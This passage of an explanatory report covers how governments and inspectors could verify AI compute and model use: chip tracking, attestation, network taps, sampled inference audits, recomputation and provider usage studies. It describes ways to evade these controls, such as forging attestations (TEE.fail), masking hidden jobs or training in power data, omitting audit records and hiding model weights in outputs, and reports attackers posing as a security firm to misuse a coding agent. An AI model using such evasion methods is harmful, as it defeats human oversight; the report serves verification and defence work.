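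A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Chips in a foreign data centre would pass a location check even if a Chinese company were renting them, which American export rules generally allow as long as the company is not under sanctions and the use is permitted.

### Seeing data centres from outside

The largest data centres are difficult to hide. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that, so a site with 100,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts. Satellites can photograph its cooling units and substation, and the power company will have a record of the connection.

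Estimating a site's computing power from its electricity supply is less certain. An Nvidia B200 performs about three times as many operations per watt as an A100 from 2020, so two sites with the same power supply could differ threefold in computing power. An analyst would need to know which chips were inside, which can't be seen in a photograph of the roof.

Outside observers also miss a great deal. Epoch AI reports in *AI Chip Owners* that its public survey of large AI data centres still covers less than half of the world's estimated AI computing power. Governments with better satellites and intelligence can presumably do better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, such as devices attached to the chips and interviews with staff. A cluster of 2,000 chips needs about 4 megawatts,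 which would not stand out much among factories. A server with eight chips needs about as much power as two home chargers for electric cars.

### How small a cluster matters

Proposals for verifying rules on AI differ widely in the smallest cluster they would count. Baker and colleagues cover rules on the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly so that inspectors can leave smaller users alone. Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their proposed agreement would ban any cluster above about 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

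The limit of 16 makes sense if the aim is to control training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. If chips achieve half their maximum 8-bit speed, a cluster of 16 H100s performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, it would take about two years to reach the higher threshold and about a week to reach the lower one. Someone could therefore carry out a modest training run in secret, but would struggle to train anything close to the largest models.

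The same limit is much less useful for controlling the use of finished models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published figures for one day of its service in early 2025. It used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 8-bit speed. Its models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. That is about 741 million output tokens per server, or about 1.5 million answers if the average answer is 500 tokens long.

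An isolated server would do less, because DeepSeek's model was too big for one server's memory and ran on several working together. Someone with a single server would need a smaller model or newer chips. A cruder comparison also gives a lower figure. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to support both its research and around a billion users. At that ratio, an eight-chip server would serve about 4,700 people, though this is an underestimate because much of OpenAI's computing power goes to research. Even at a tenth of the DeepSeek figure, an isolated server could produce 150,000 answers a day, enough for a sizeable organisation, a large fraud scheme or a military planning staff.

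The table extends these calculations to larger clusters. It assumes 2 kilowatts per chip, half the maximum speed during training, and DeepSeek's rate for answers.

| H100-equivalents | Electricity needed | Time to perform 10^25 training operations | Answers in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 kW | 40 years | 1.5 million |
| 16 | 32 kW | 20 years | 3 million |
| 2,000 | 4 MW | Two months | 370 million |
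| 30,000 | 60 MW | Four days | 5.6 billion |
| 200,000 | 400 MW | 14 hours | 37 billion |

The row for 30,000 chips shows the effect of a small accounting error. In a world with 3 million AI chips, a 1 per cent error could miss 30,000, enough for a large training project. With a stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents, the same percentage error could miss 200,000. In a month, those 200,000 could match the estimated computation used to train Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 operations, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known training run. The error in public estimates is far larger than 1 per cent, and smuggled chips alone make up about 3 per cent of the stock.

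A 1 per cent error would also leave enough chips uncounted to support a great deal of AI use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that about 431,000 H100-equivalents, working 55 per cent of the time, could handle all of China's AI use, from chatbots to surveillance. The 200,000 missing chips could handle almost half of it. The estimate rests on rough assumptions about how much people use AI, so only its order of magnitude matters here.

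ChinaTalk's totals also show why a country's chip count is a poor measure of its AI use. ChinaTalk put China's stock at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting supplies and at 2.8 million by estimating from demand. The close match depends on the second estimate's assumption that only 20 per cent of the chips are running at any moment. At 10 per cent, the same demand would imply 5.6 million chips, and at 30 per cent, 1.9 million. To estimate AI use, an inspector would need to know what share of the chips was running as well as how many there were.

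The H100-equivalent can mislead as a unit because it measures the speed of arithmetic, while answering requests also depends on memory and connections between chips. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports on an Epoch AI index that accounts for these factors. By that index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 for long tasks by AI agents, although its 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high. Six GB300s would fit under Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents and could do the work of 48 H200s on such tasks. The index is a model of what hardware could do, and in one test the GB300 achieved only about half of the predicted rate. But the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, against 2.6 times for 8-bit operations, so AI use could keep rising under a fixed cap in H100-equivalents.

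### What the law requires companies to report

Several governments have written laws with requirements that are triggered by computing power. Most of these laws are based on the number of operations a developer used to train a model, on the theory that larger training runs tend to produce more capable and potentially more dangerous models.

| Measure | Who has to report | What they report | Status |
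|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; on request, documents on training, computing power and intended tasks | Has applied to new models since August 2025; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Developers using more than 10^26 operations; owners of clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Training plans and safety tests; location and power of clusters | President Biden signed it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
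| California's SB 53 | Developers using more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Safety plans, a report on each new model, serious incidents, and summaries of risks from the developer's own internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, on similar terms | Safety plans and serious incidents | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
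| US Commerce Department's cloud rule | American cloud companies with foreign customers | Customers' identities and certain large training runs | A proposal since January 2024, with no final rule |

The thresholds apply to very large projects. On the assumptions used above, 2,000 H100s would take about two months to reach the European threshold and about 20 months to reach California's. The revoked American order would have covered only clusters of at least roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. That order was the closest the United States has come to an official register of large AI sites, and Congress has not passed a replacement.

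These reports contain little information about how models are used. The European law requires a developer to describe a model's intended tasks and forbidden uses, but not what customers do with it. A model just below the threshold may have far more users than one above it. California's summaries of risk from internal use are more relevant, because they concern what a developer does with its own models. But they cover only catastrophic risks, which a developer could describe without revealing how much of its research is done by AI.

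Checks on cloud customers would show who is using the chips being counted. A cloud company already knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and the Commerce Department's proposal would have required American companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. ChinaTalk argues that Washington needs a scheme like this to learn how China uses American computing power. Identity checks would help catch sanctioned firms that rent chips through shell companies. They would also help monitors follow large training projects, which need many chips for a long time and so produce a recognisable bill.

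Customer checks would be less helpful for monitoring ordinary use, because the customer is often a middleman. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A perfect customer check at Microsoft would identify OpenAI, but none of OpenAI's billion or so users. Companies that own their chips present a similar problem. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its own products and outside customers, and Epoch AI cannot tell which of these uses takes the most computing power at the big cloud companies. A monitor would need internal accounts or [evidence from the hardware about what it was running] to find out, and a chip count includes neither.

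### Models on personal computers

Chip counts leave out most personal hardware. Epoch AI excludes Nvidia's gaming graphics cards from its figures because they are not made for data centres. Yet these cards can run AI models. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Many are too weak to run a capable model, but registering even the most powerful ones would mean registering the property of millions of people.

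A model fits on one card if its parameters fit in the card's memory. Developers can store each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, which leaves room for the model's working data. At 8-bit precision, the card is less than half as fast as an H100, so a person could own more than 30 RTX 5090s and stay below Scher and colleagues' limit.

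In August 2025 Epoch AI compared benchmark scores and found that open-weight models able to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This comparison may understate the gap, because developers can tune small models to do well on familiar tests. A home computer is also much slower than a data centre at long agent tasks. The measurement is more than a year old, and the gap may have changed. If it is still about the same, any harmful ability that appears first in a company's closely monitored model could be available on unmonitored home computers within about a year, provided developers keep publishing comparable models.

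Chip controls could slow this process, because developers have to train an open-weight model on a large cluster before anyone can download it. Limits on training these models, or on releasing the trained models, could therefore delay the next generation of home models, but they would not affect the copies people already have.

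## Checking which models and tasks the hardware runs

A data centre could register every chip it owns and still run a model that an agreement forbids. An inspector needs evidence about the computation itself to detect this. The most direct evidence is the model, the requests and the answers, but these are what the owner most wants to keep secret. Most technical proposals are therefore methods for testing these records, or the machines that produce them, without letting the inspector read the records.

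### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues start from a declaration in which the owner of a large cluster reports what it used the chips for. Inspectors check whether the declared uses are genuine and permitted, then look for uses the owner left out. A declaration may be false, as when a company reports running a tested model but ran another. An owner may also accurately declare a forbidden use and hope that nobody notices. Undeclared work may run on chips the inspectors know about, or in a hidden cluster, which they would have to find by tracking chips.

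These four possibilities need separate checks, and a careful violator will exploit the weakest check. Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of spotting a false declaration, 90 per cent for a forbidden use that the owner declares, 80 per cent for undeclared work on known chips and 20 per cent for a hidden cluster. The system then has about a 20 per cent chance of catching a violator who knows its weaknesses, and better checks on declarations would not raise that chance. A violator could also combine several small violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower threshold for each check than for the agreement as a whole.

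Inspectors can look for undeclared work on known chips by adding up chip-hours, much as nuclear inspectors add up plutonium. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the jobs that inspectors have checked account for 6.9 million, the other 300,000 might be idle time, repairs or a violation. On H100s running at half their maximum 8-bit speed, 300,000 chip-hours are enough for a training run of about 10^24 operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. They are also enough to produce more than two billion answers at the rate DeepSeek reported for its service. A gap of 4 per cent is therefore tolerable if the aim is to stop the largest training projects, which need far more computation, but it allows a great deal of undeclared AI use.

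Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four possibilities by itself. Three are technical and use chip security features, network taps and analog sensors. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

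### Security features inside the chip

A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties run a program on data they want to keep secret from each other. They inspect the program in advance and send it their data in encrypted form. The chip runs the program without exposing the data, then signs the result.

The same feature makes possible attestation, in which hardware cryptographically signs a statement about what software or model it is running. The statement could be, for example, that a particular model produced a particular answer to a particular request. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

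Inspectors would also need to know that the owner had not deleted some certificates or avoided making them. Baker and colleagues outline how secure boot could help, by approving only system software that logs every job. On-chip features could give a more detailed view of what a chip does than any other technical layer. Baker and colleagues think only these features and network taps might work for small deployments of advanced models, whose power use could fall within a power meter's margin of error.

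The drawback is that the party under inspection owns the chips. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing that used a device costing less than $1,000. They placed the device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations, which let them forge evidence that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. The attack needs physical access to the server, which the owner of a data centre always has. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind.

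Manufacturers can repair some flaws with new software, but flaws in the circuits require new chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government may also distrust the company that made the chips, as Washington would distrust Huawei. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Attestation is useful between a cloud company and its customers, but on present hardware it is weak evidence when a government is prepared to attack its own machines.

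Chips could be built to run a job only with a valid licence. This would disable smuggled chips as well as detect them, but it would give whoever issued the licences the power to shut down another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Network taps and power meters

Inspectors can use separate monitoring devices to avoid having to trust the AI chips. A network tap copies data as it passes between servers, or between individual chips, and logs a random sample. Inspectors compare the sample with the traffic the declared job should have produced. Both sides can examine the design of a simple tap, and an older factory can make it. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused work to design and install, whereas a new feature inside AI chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of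 them.

The host has reason to worry that a tap could also be used to steal data or sabotage the network. An optical splitter would reduce the risk of sabotage. It is a passive component that divides the light in a fibre, so the inspector's computer can receive a copy of the traffic without a connection for sending anything back. To guard against data theft, the host would still have to control what left that computer.

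The closer a tap is to the chips, the more it can record. A tap between server racks misses everything that happens inside a rack. But a tap between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign connections that they often build into the same package as the chip. Taps also reveal little about encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key.

Analog sensors measure physical effects of computation, such as power use, heat and electromagnetic signals. Suppose a company declares a job that should keep its chips busy for ten hours, but the meters show them at full power for twelve. The extra two hours could come from inefficient software or from a second job. A violator would try to disguise a second job as inefficiency, for example by declaring badly written code and running an efficient version of it. Inspectors would therefore have to estimate how fast the declared job could have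 run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

An estimate accurate to within 5 per cent would still let the operator of a 10,000-chip cluster hide work equal to the output of 500 chips. Sensors on every chip would be more precise than sensors on each rack, but they would cost more and require millions of devices. Meters cannot show that a declaration is truthful, so inspectors would have to combine them with a method that checks the declared work.

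### An inference audit step by step

Suppose a provider is allowed to offer only a tested model and must refuse certain requests about pathogens. Harack and colleagues describe the parts of an audit that could check whether the provider follows these rules without exposing its customers' conversations.

Before the service starts, the provider submits an inference plan. The plan identifies the model by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from all its parameters, and lists the chips that will run it. It can also include forbidden topics, limits on the computation for each request, and different rules for different groups of users. The fingerprint and the list of chips would be enough to check a rule that providers may run only tested models. Inspectors check the plan, and the hardware could be set not to start without their approval.

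Each time the model answers a request, the system records the model's fingerprint, the request, the answer and details such as the time. It then calculates a cryptographic commitment, a short code that would change if even one letter of the record changed, but that doesn't reveal the record's contents. A good scheme mixes in a secret random number, because otherwise an inspector could guess a short record and test the guess against the code. The inspectors receive the commitments, and the provider keeps the records.

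Suppose that at the end of a day the inspectors hold ten million commitments and choose 300 at random. The provider sends the 300 records and a copy of the model, all encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and guard together. Computers there check that the records match the commitments, rerun the model on the same requests to compare the answers, and then apply the inspectors' own tests for forbidden topics. The data centre deletes the data afterwards, without showing the records to the inspectors or the tests to the provider.

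Only a pass or fail result leaves the building. Baker and colleagues point out that such a small output makes it hard to steal secrets. Three hundred results contain at most 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes, whereas a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A faulty chip might cause a fail, so inspectors would normally ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.

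These steps must happen in order. The plan must come first, since otherwise the provider could describe whatever it had already done. If the provider knew in advance which 300 requests the inspectors would choose, it could run the approved model for those and another model for the rest. If it could commit after the selection, it could rewrite the chosen records. Because every record is already fixed when the inspectors choose, the provider has to comply throughout or risk being caught.

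Rerunning a sample of 300 requests will probably expose a provider that uses the wrong model for 1 per cent of answers. If the provider does so for one answer in 1,000, inspectors who check 300 answers a day have a 26 per cent chance of catching it on the first day and a 95 per cent chance within ten days. Rerunning 300 requests out of ten million would add only 0.03 per cent to the total computation, even if each check took ten times as much as the original request.

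The calculation assumes that every answer has a commitment. A provider that made its own commitments could leave out the forbidden answers, so inspectors would sample from an incomplete list. Harack and colleagues therefore want the commitments to come from confidential computing or inspected network hardware. Any weakness in the method used would also weaken the audit.

An audit also finds violations only after they have happened. Inspectors would want results within hours, while a defence ministry might insist on a delay of months so that the records were out of date. The need for a neutral data centre is another obstacle. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and no two rival governments have built any.

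### Attestation, recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs

The neutral data centre relies on recomputation, which means running the model again to see whether it gives the recorded answer. Attestation is only as reliable as the chip and its key, but it is quicker because the chip signs its statement while it works. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that Nvidia's protected mode slowed most typical requests by less than 7 per cent, and that the slowdown almost disappeared for large models and long texts.

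A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A provider could use one to prove that a model it had committed to produced a certain answer, without showing anyone the model. The inspector would not have to trust the provider's chips or build a neutral data centre. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced such a proof, smaller than 200 kilobytes, for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The computation itself normally takes less than a second, so proving it probably took around a thousand times as long or more. Harack and colleagues consider attestation the only method currently fast enough to use on every request.

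| Method | What it can prove | What it depends on | Measured cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A chip signed a statement that it ran a particular program and model | The security of the chip and its key | Usually less than 7 per cent | Commercially available, with known physical attacks |
| Recomputation | The declared model gives the recorded answer, within a tolerance | A facility that both sides trust with the model and records | Roughly one extra run for each record checked | Laboratory tests and early pilots |
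| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced the answer from the given request | Mathematics and correctly written software | Up to 15 minutes for one pass through a medium-sized model | Research |

None of these methods shows by itself that the machine did nothing else. A provider could supply a valid proof for each permitted answer and use the rest of its chips for forbidden work. Inspectors would still have to account for the remaining chip-hours, or use secure boot to ensure that every job left a record.

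### Experiments and prototypes

Recomputation is difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same request. A model normally chooses each token partly at random. Chips also add long lists of numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes a word in the answer. An inspector who demanded an exact match would therefore accuse honest providers.

*DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) deals with this by requiring the provider to use an agreed random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. This leaves an honest provider very little freedom over its output, so the checker can compare each token with the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen. The experiment tested whether the method could detect a provider secretly using a compressed, 4-bit version of the model. After 300 tokens, the compressed version scored as more suspicious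 than the original in over 99.9 per cent of comparisons. This required no extra work from the provider, but a variant in which the provider also saved small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens.

Someone who controls a server could steal a model by hiding its parameters in small variations in ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a detector for this on several open-weight models. On one with 30 billion parameters, it limited the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. This would make the theft more than 200 times slower. The result also matters for monitoring use, because a stolen model can run where no inspector is watching.

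These are good results, and the checks can be quick because the checker already has the full answer and can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. But the experiments used smaller models than the leading commercial ones, and a government trying to defeat the check would have more time and money than the researchers who simulated such an attempt. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might also invent records of computations that never took place, which inspectors would need further tests to catch. If the inspectors use the same type of chip as the provider, a hidden flaw could affect both. They could instead imitate the chip in software, but one expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as using a real one.

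The hardware engineering firm Amodo and the startup Lucid Computing say they are testing more complete systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post from the summer of 2026 or later, describes both companies' work. Amodo says it is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The taps would capture the traffic, and recomputation would check whether the declared model produced it. The firm also reports work on power analysis and on wiping a chip's memory, which could show that no undeclared model remained there.

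According to the same post, Lucid runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods, controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. If it works as described, this is the kind of test the field most needs. For now these are the developers' own claims, and the post gives no error rates or running costs for either project.

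### Telling training from inference

An agreement might allow a data centre to answer requests but forbid it to train new models. Inspectors could try to classify its work without seeing any records. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and exchange data at regular intervals, which makes their power use rise and fall together. The load on a chatbot service varies over the day with its users' habits.

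A violator could disguise these patterns, for instance by running useless calculations to smooth out power use. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect classification by power use to be difficult against a capable government, though temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record the power use of each known type of work. Baker and colleagues treat classification only as a supplement. Even perfect classification would be too coarse for most rules on use, since it could identify inference but not whether the model is translating contracts or selecting targets.

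Limiting the connections between groups of chips is more promising, because it would slow forbidden training rather than only reveal it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. Chips that are running a model only need to receive and send text, which takes little capacity. At the rate DeepSeek reported, 128 chips would receive and produce about 630,000 tokens a second, or roughly two megabytes. Groups of chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full exchange at 16 bits each would be 200 gigabytes and would take 28 hours over a link that carries two megabytes a second. A training run with 10,000 exchanges would take more than 30 years.

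Inspectors could check such a limit by examining the cables and then monitoring the building, without reading any code. However, newer training methods weaken the limit. If the groups exchanged updates only once every 100 steps, communication in the same run would take about four months, and compressing the updates to 4 bits would cut that to one month. The 128 chips could also adapt an existing model without using the slow link. Developers also now train models partly by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good ones, and much of that work is inference.

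### A tested model and a lawful use

A successful audit shows that the approved model produced the recorded answers, but not that anyone used them lawfully. If a security consultant and a criminal pasted the same login code into a chatbot, their records would match and both would pass the audit.

An inference plan can narrow the gap by reserving some kinds of help for approved users. The audit could then confirm that the account was on the approved list, but not who was using it or what they did with the answer. It could also test the text for forbidden topics. Every rule must then be one that a computer can apply to digital records. Judging a user's purpose requires a closer reading of those records, and often information they do not contain.

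AI agents add another difficulty because they can use outside tools such as the internet. Harack and colleagues say their scheme is not sufficient by itself for computations that do this. Suppose an agent logs in to another company's server, reads a page and changes a file. The data centre's records can contain the agent's commands and the replies it received, but the neutral facility can't recreate the other server as it was at that moment or confirm what the commands did there. Agents could also use such connections to send data out or bring it in. As agents take over more work, a growing share of AI use will be harder to audit this way.

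Technical checks could confirm that a known data centre runs only tested models. They could also measure totals, such as the tokens a laboratory uses for its own research, but not what share of that research the AI did. They could support a claim that a model or task is absent, but only for the machines in the scheme.

### Weapons and other mobile devices

Armed forces run some of their AI in data centres, where an audit might be possible if they could keep the location secret. Harack and colleagues suggest building small data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors would examine the equipment, and sensors would show whether anyone opened the container later. The armed forces could then move it anywhere and send the commitments through their own network. If the container lost contact for too long, they would have to bring it back for another inspection.

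A drone or missile with AI on board is much harder to check because it carries its own computer, spends much of its time out of contact and may never return. Two drones with different software can also look and weigh the same, so inspectors have no equivalent of the neutron readings that distinguished the Soviet SS-20 from the SS-25.

One option is to limit what the AI can control, which inspectors might verify by confirming that a drone's navigation computer has no connection to the circuit that fires its weapon. They would have to repeat the check on many drones, and an adversary could learn a good deal from seeing the wiring. The owner could also partly evade the limit by having a computer at headquarters send the order to fire. The limit would still restrict the weapon, which would need a radio link that an enemy might jam. Another option is to show that the onboard processor, memory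 or power supply is too weak for full autonomy. That evidence would lose value if developers learned to fit more capable models onto the same hardware.

If the rule concerns how the AI behaves, inspectors have to establish that a model is acceptable and that the weapon contains that model. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that even current tests of the model are inadequate. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards, but AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour before it happens.

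Proving which model is installed would require new hardware. In the least speculative design that Harack and colleagues describe, technicians load the approved model at a secure site with both sides present. The device encrypts the model with a key that exists only in its circuits, and the inspectors record a fingerprint of the encrypted model. They could later read the fingerprint again, perhaps even from wreckage, without being able to copy the model. Damaging the device would destroy the key. Nobody is known to have built such a system, and Harack and colleagues guess that building one would take several years.

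The owner could still change the software after the inspection. Loading a missile into a silo takes hours and requires cranes that a satellite can photograph, whereas updating a drone may take minutes and require only a cable. A fingerprint would reveal the change only if inspectors checked the device again. Permanently binding the device to one model would prevent the change, but it would also prevent legitimate updates, which armed forces make often and may need urgently during a war.

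Controls on the chip could enforce simple rules while the weapon was in use. Similarly, civilian satellite-navigation receivers already have to shut down above certain speeds and altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide a missile. But a defence ministry is unlikely to accept a weapon that might switch itself off in combat. The ministry would also own the device, so its engineers could study the rules and look for ways round them.

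Sealed logs interfere less with operations. The weapon records what its sensors detected, what the AI proposed and what commands people gave, and commits to each record immediately. The state keeps the contents secret until an agreed date, perhaps years after the conflict. It could send the commitments in daily bundles so the other side couldn't count its drones from the number of messages. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed this kind of logging in 2013. It needs no speculative technology, although a device that operates for months might run out of storage.

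Logs are the most practical way to check a rule that a person must approve each target, although inspectors would need some assurance that the data came from the real operation. Many legal questions, such as whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians, are also hard to turn into a computer test. If human experts had to read the logs, they would also learn about tactics and equipment. A long delay before they read them would make those secrets less valuable, but it would also give a violator years before anyone found out. Some states might accept the delay, since the prospect of a later investigation could still deter the worst abuses.

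Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. For rules on computation in data centres, the rating rises from "no" to "yes" over the same period. The weapons rules rate slightly higher today, presumably because inspectors could already examine some hardware if the owner let them. Their rating would improve less because money and engineering address only part of the problem. Researchers might develop a reliable fingerprint for an installed model, but inspections could still expose the weapon's design, and its owner would still want to update the software in secret. A data centre, by contrast, stays in one place, where both sides can install equipment and monitor the site continuously.

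States may therefore apply such checks to only a few types of weapon. Harack and colleagues expect any agreement to focus on the types whose failure or misuse could do the most damage, just as rival governments have limited nuclear weapons but not most conventional ones.

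## Auditing AI use through providers' records

Hardware audits could show which model answered a request, but not what the person wanted from it. The text of the conversation is better evidence of that, and the company that ran the model often keeps it. Managers at the insurance company whose staff took up AI without a board decision would have to question 400 people to learn what they do with chatbots, and some would forget or prefer not to say. But the providers' servers logged the requests as they arrived, including those from personal accounts.

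Millions of separate decisions to use AI result in requests to a few companies' servers. The companies' logs would give an auditor a sampling frame that users could not supply, since nobody could list every request a country's workers send. In a usage audit, the auditor examines these records, in full or by sample, to establish what people used the AI for. So far, the providers have done most of this work themselves.

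### How a privacy-preserving usage study works

Providers cannot publish their customers' conversations, and they have good reasons to limit how many of their own staff read them. *Clio* (2024) introduced an Anthropic system in which a model reads the conversations and analysts see only summaries of large groups of them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) sets out the system's steps and examines how it can leak private details.

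Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he had a kidney transplant at a named hospital in March, and asks whether his new tablets could cause a rash. If the provider includes his conversation in a random sample, a model reads it and writes a short description of what he wanted. The model is told to leave out anything that could identify him, so it might write "asks about the side effects of a medicine".

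Software then converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close. A model writes a summary of each group. The man's question might be grouped with 2,000 others under "questions about medicines". The system deletes groups with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations, because a small group could identify a particular person. Another model scores each remaining summary for privacy, from 1 (contains details such as names) to 5 (contains only generalities). The provider can then publish the summaries that pass and the share of conversations in each group.

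Groups found in this way change from one sample to the next, which makes trends hard to measure. To track a total over time, a provider can instead have the model sort conversations into fixed categories. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's Claude models, does this with a list of more than 3,000 work tasks. In the January 2026 edition, the ten most common tasks made up 24 per cent of the sampled conversations.

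The model that sorts the conversations makes mistakes. Clio's developers tested it on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew, and it reconstructed the subjects with 94 per cent accuracy. Real conversations are messier, so its accuracy on them may be lower.

Errors of this size do limited damage to an estimate of a large total. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of conversations about programming and mistakes 5 per cent of other conversations for programming. If it labels 36 per cent of a sample as programming, the true share p satisfies

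0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.36

so p is about 36.5 per cent. The two kinds of error almost cancel out, and an analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them anyway. The correction fails for a subject that makes up only 0.1 per cent of conversations. If the error rate on other conversations were 4.9 per cent instead of 5, the corrected estimate would be wrong by more than the share it was trying to measure.

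### What the studies have found

*How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025 by economists at OpenAI and Harvard, covered more than a million conversations from the previous year or so. Models classified the messages, and the researchers did not read them. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80 per cent of use, and programming for only about 4 per cent. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent in a year. The researchers checked their classifiers against people's judgements of a small set of public conversations. The classifiers agreed well with the human judges on whether a message was for work but less well on its topic, on which the judges often disagreed with one another too.

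Anthropic published its own figures in the same month. Fortune (2025) reported that coding and mathematical tasks made up 36 per cent of use on Claude's consumer service, and that businesses handed whole tasks to the model in about 77 per cent of their use. The companies used different categories, but that cannot explain most of the gap between 4 and 36 per cent. The two services attract different people, so an auditor with only one company's records would get a distorted picture of AI use as a whole.

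Anthropic's Economic Index of January 2026 drew on one million conversations from Claude's consumer service and one million transcripts from business customers' software, all from November 2025. Anthropic also used Claude to assess whether each task had succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the success rate in business software was about 60 per cent for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 per cent for those over five hours. Adjusting for failures cut Anthropic's earlier estimate of how much AI could add to annual American productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to between 1.0 and 1.2. The correction was sensible, but it relies on Claude's assessment of transcripts, which seldom show whether anybody used the answer.

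The most recent edition on Anthropic's index page dates from June 2026. Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work* reports that almost 93 per cent of conversations in that edition produced something tangible, such as an explanation, a document or a program. Requests for recipes rose to 2.3 times their average at six in the evening. Homework was the most common topic in India, at 7.9 per cent. Anthropic also surveyed 9,700 users, because it could learn little from conversations about what people expect AI to do to their jobs.

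These studies are good evidence about totals on one company's service. They would be more useful to an outsider if someone other than the company had drawn the sample. None of them could show that a type of use never occurred, because deleting small groups removes the rare conversations that could disprove such a claim.

### Searching for misuse

Providers also search their records for individual customers who break the rules. These searches keep the link between a conversation and its account, which usage studies discard, because the provider needs to know which account to close. Classifiers flag suspicious conversations, and investigators read some of them, look for connected accounts and sometimes inform the police or the victims.

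OpenAI, Anthropic and others publish threat reports about misuse they have found. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The attackers had told the model they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Such reports may describe the attackers' methods, the kinds of target and the provider's response in some detail, which helps other companies defend themselves.

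Providers' reports do not include a detection rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many violations the provider missed. A provider that closes 500 accounts for fraud may have caught nearly all the fraudsters or one in a hundred. If it closes 800 the next year, fraud may have increased or the provider's classifiers may have improved. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and have reason not to tell criminals how likely they are to be caught.

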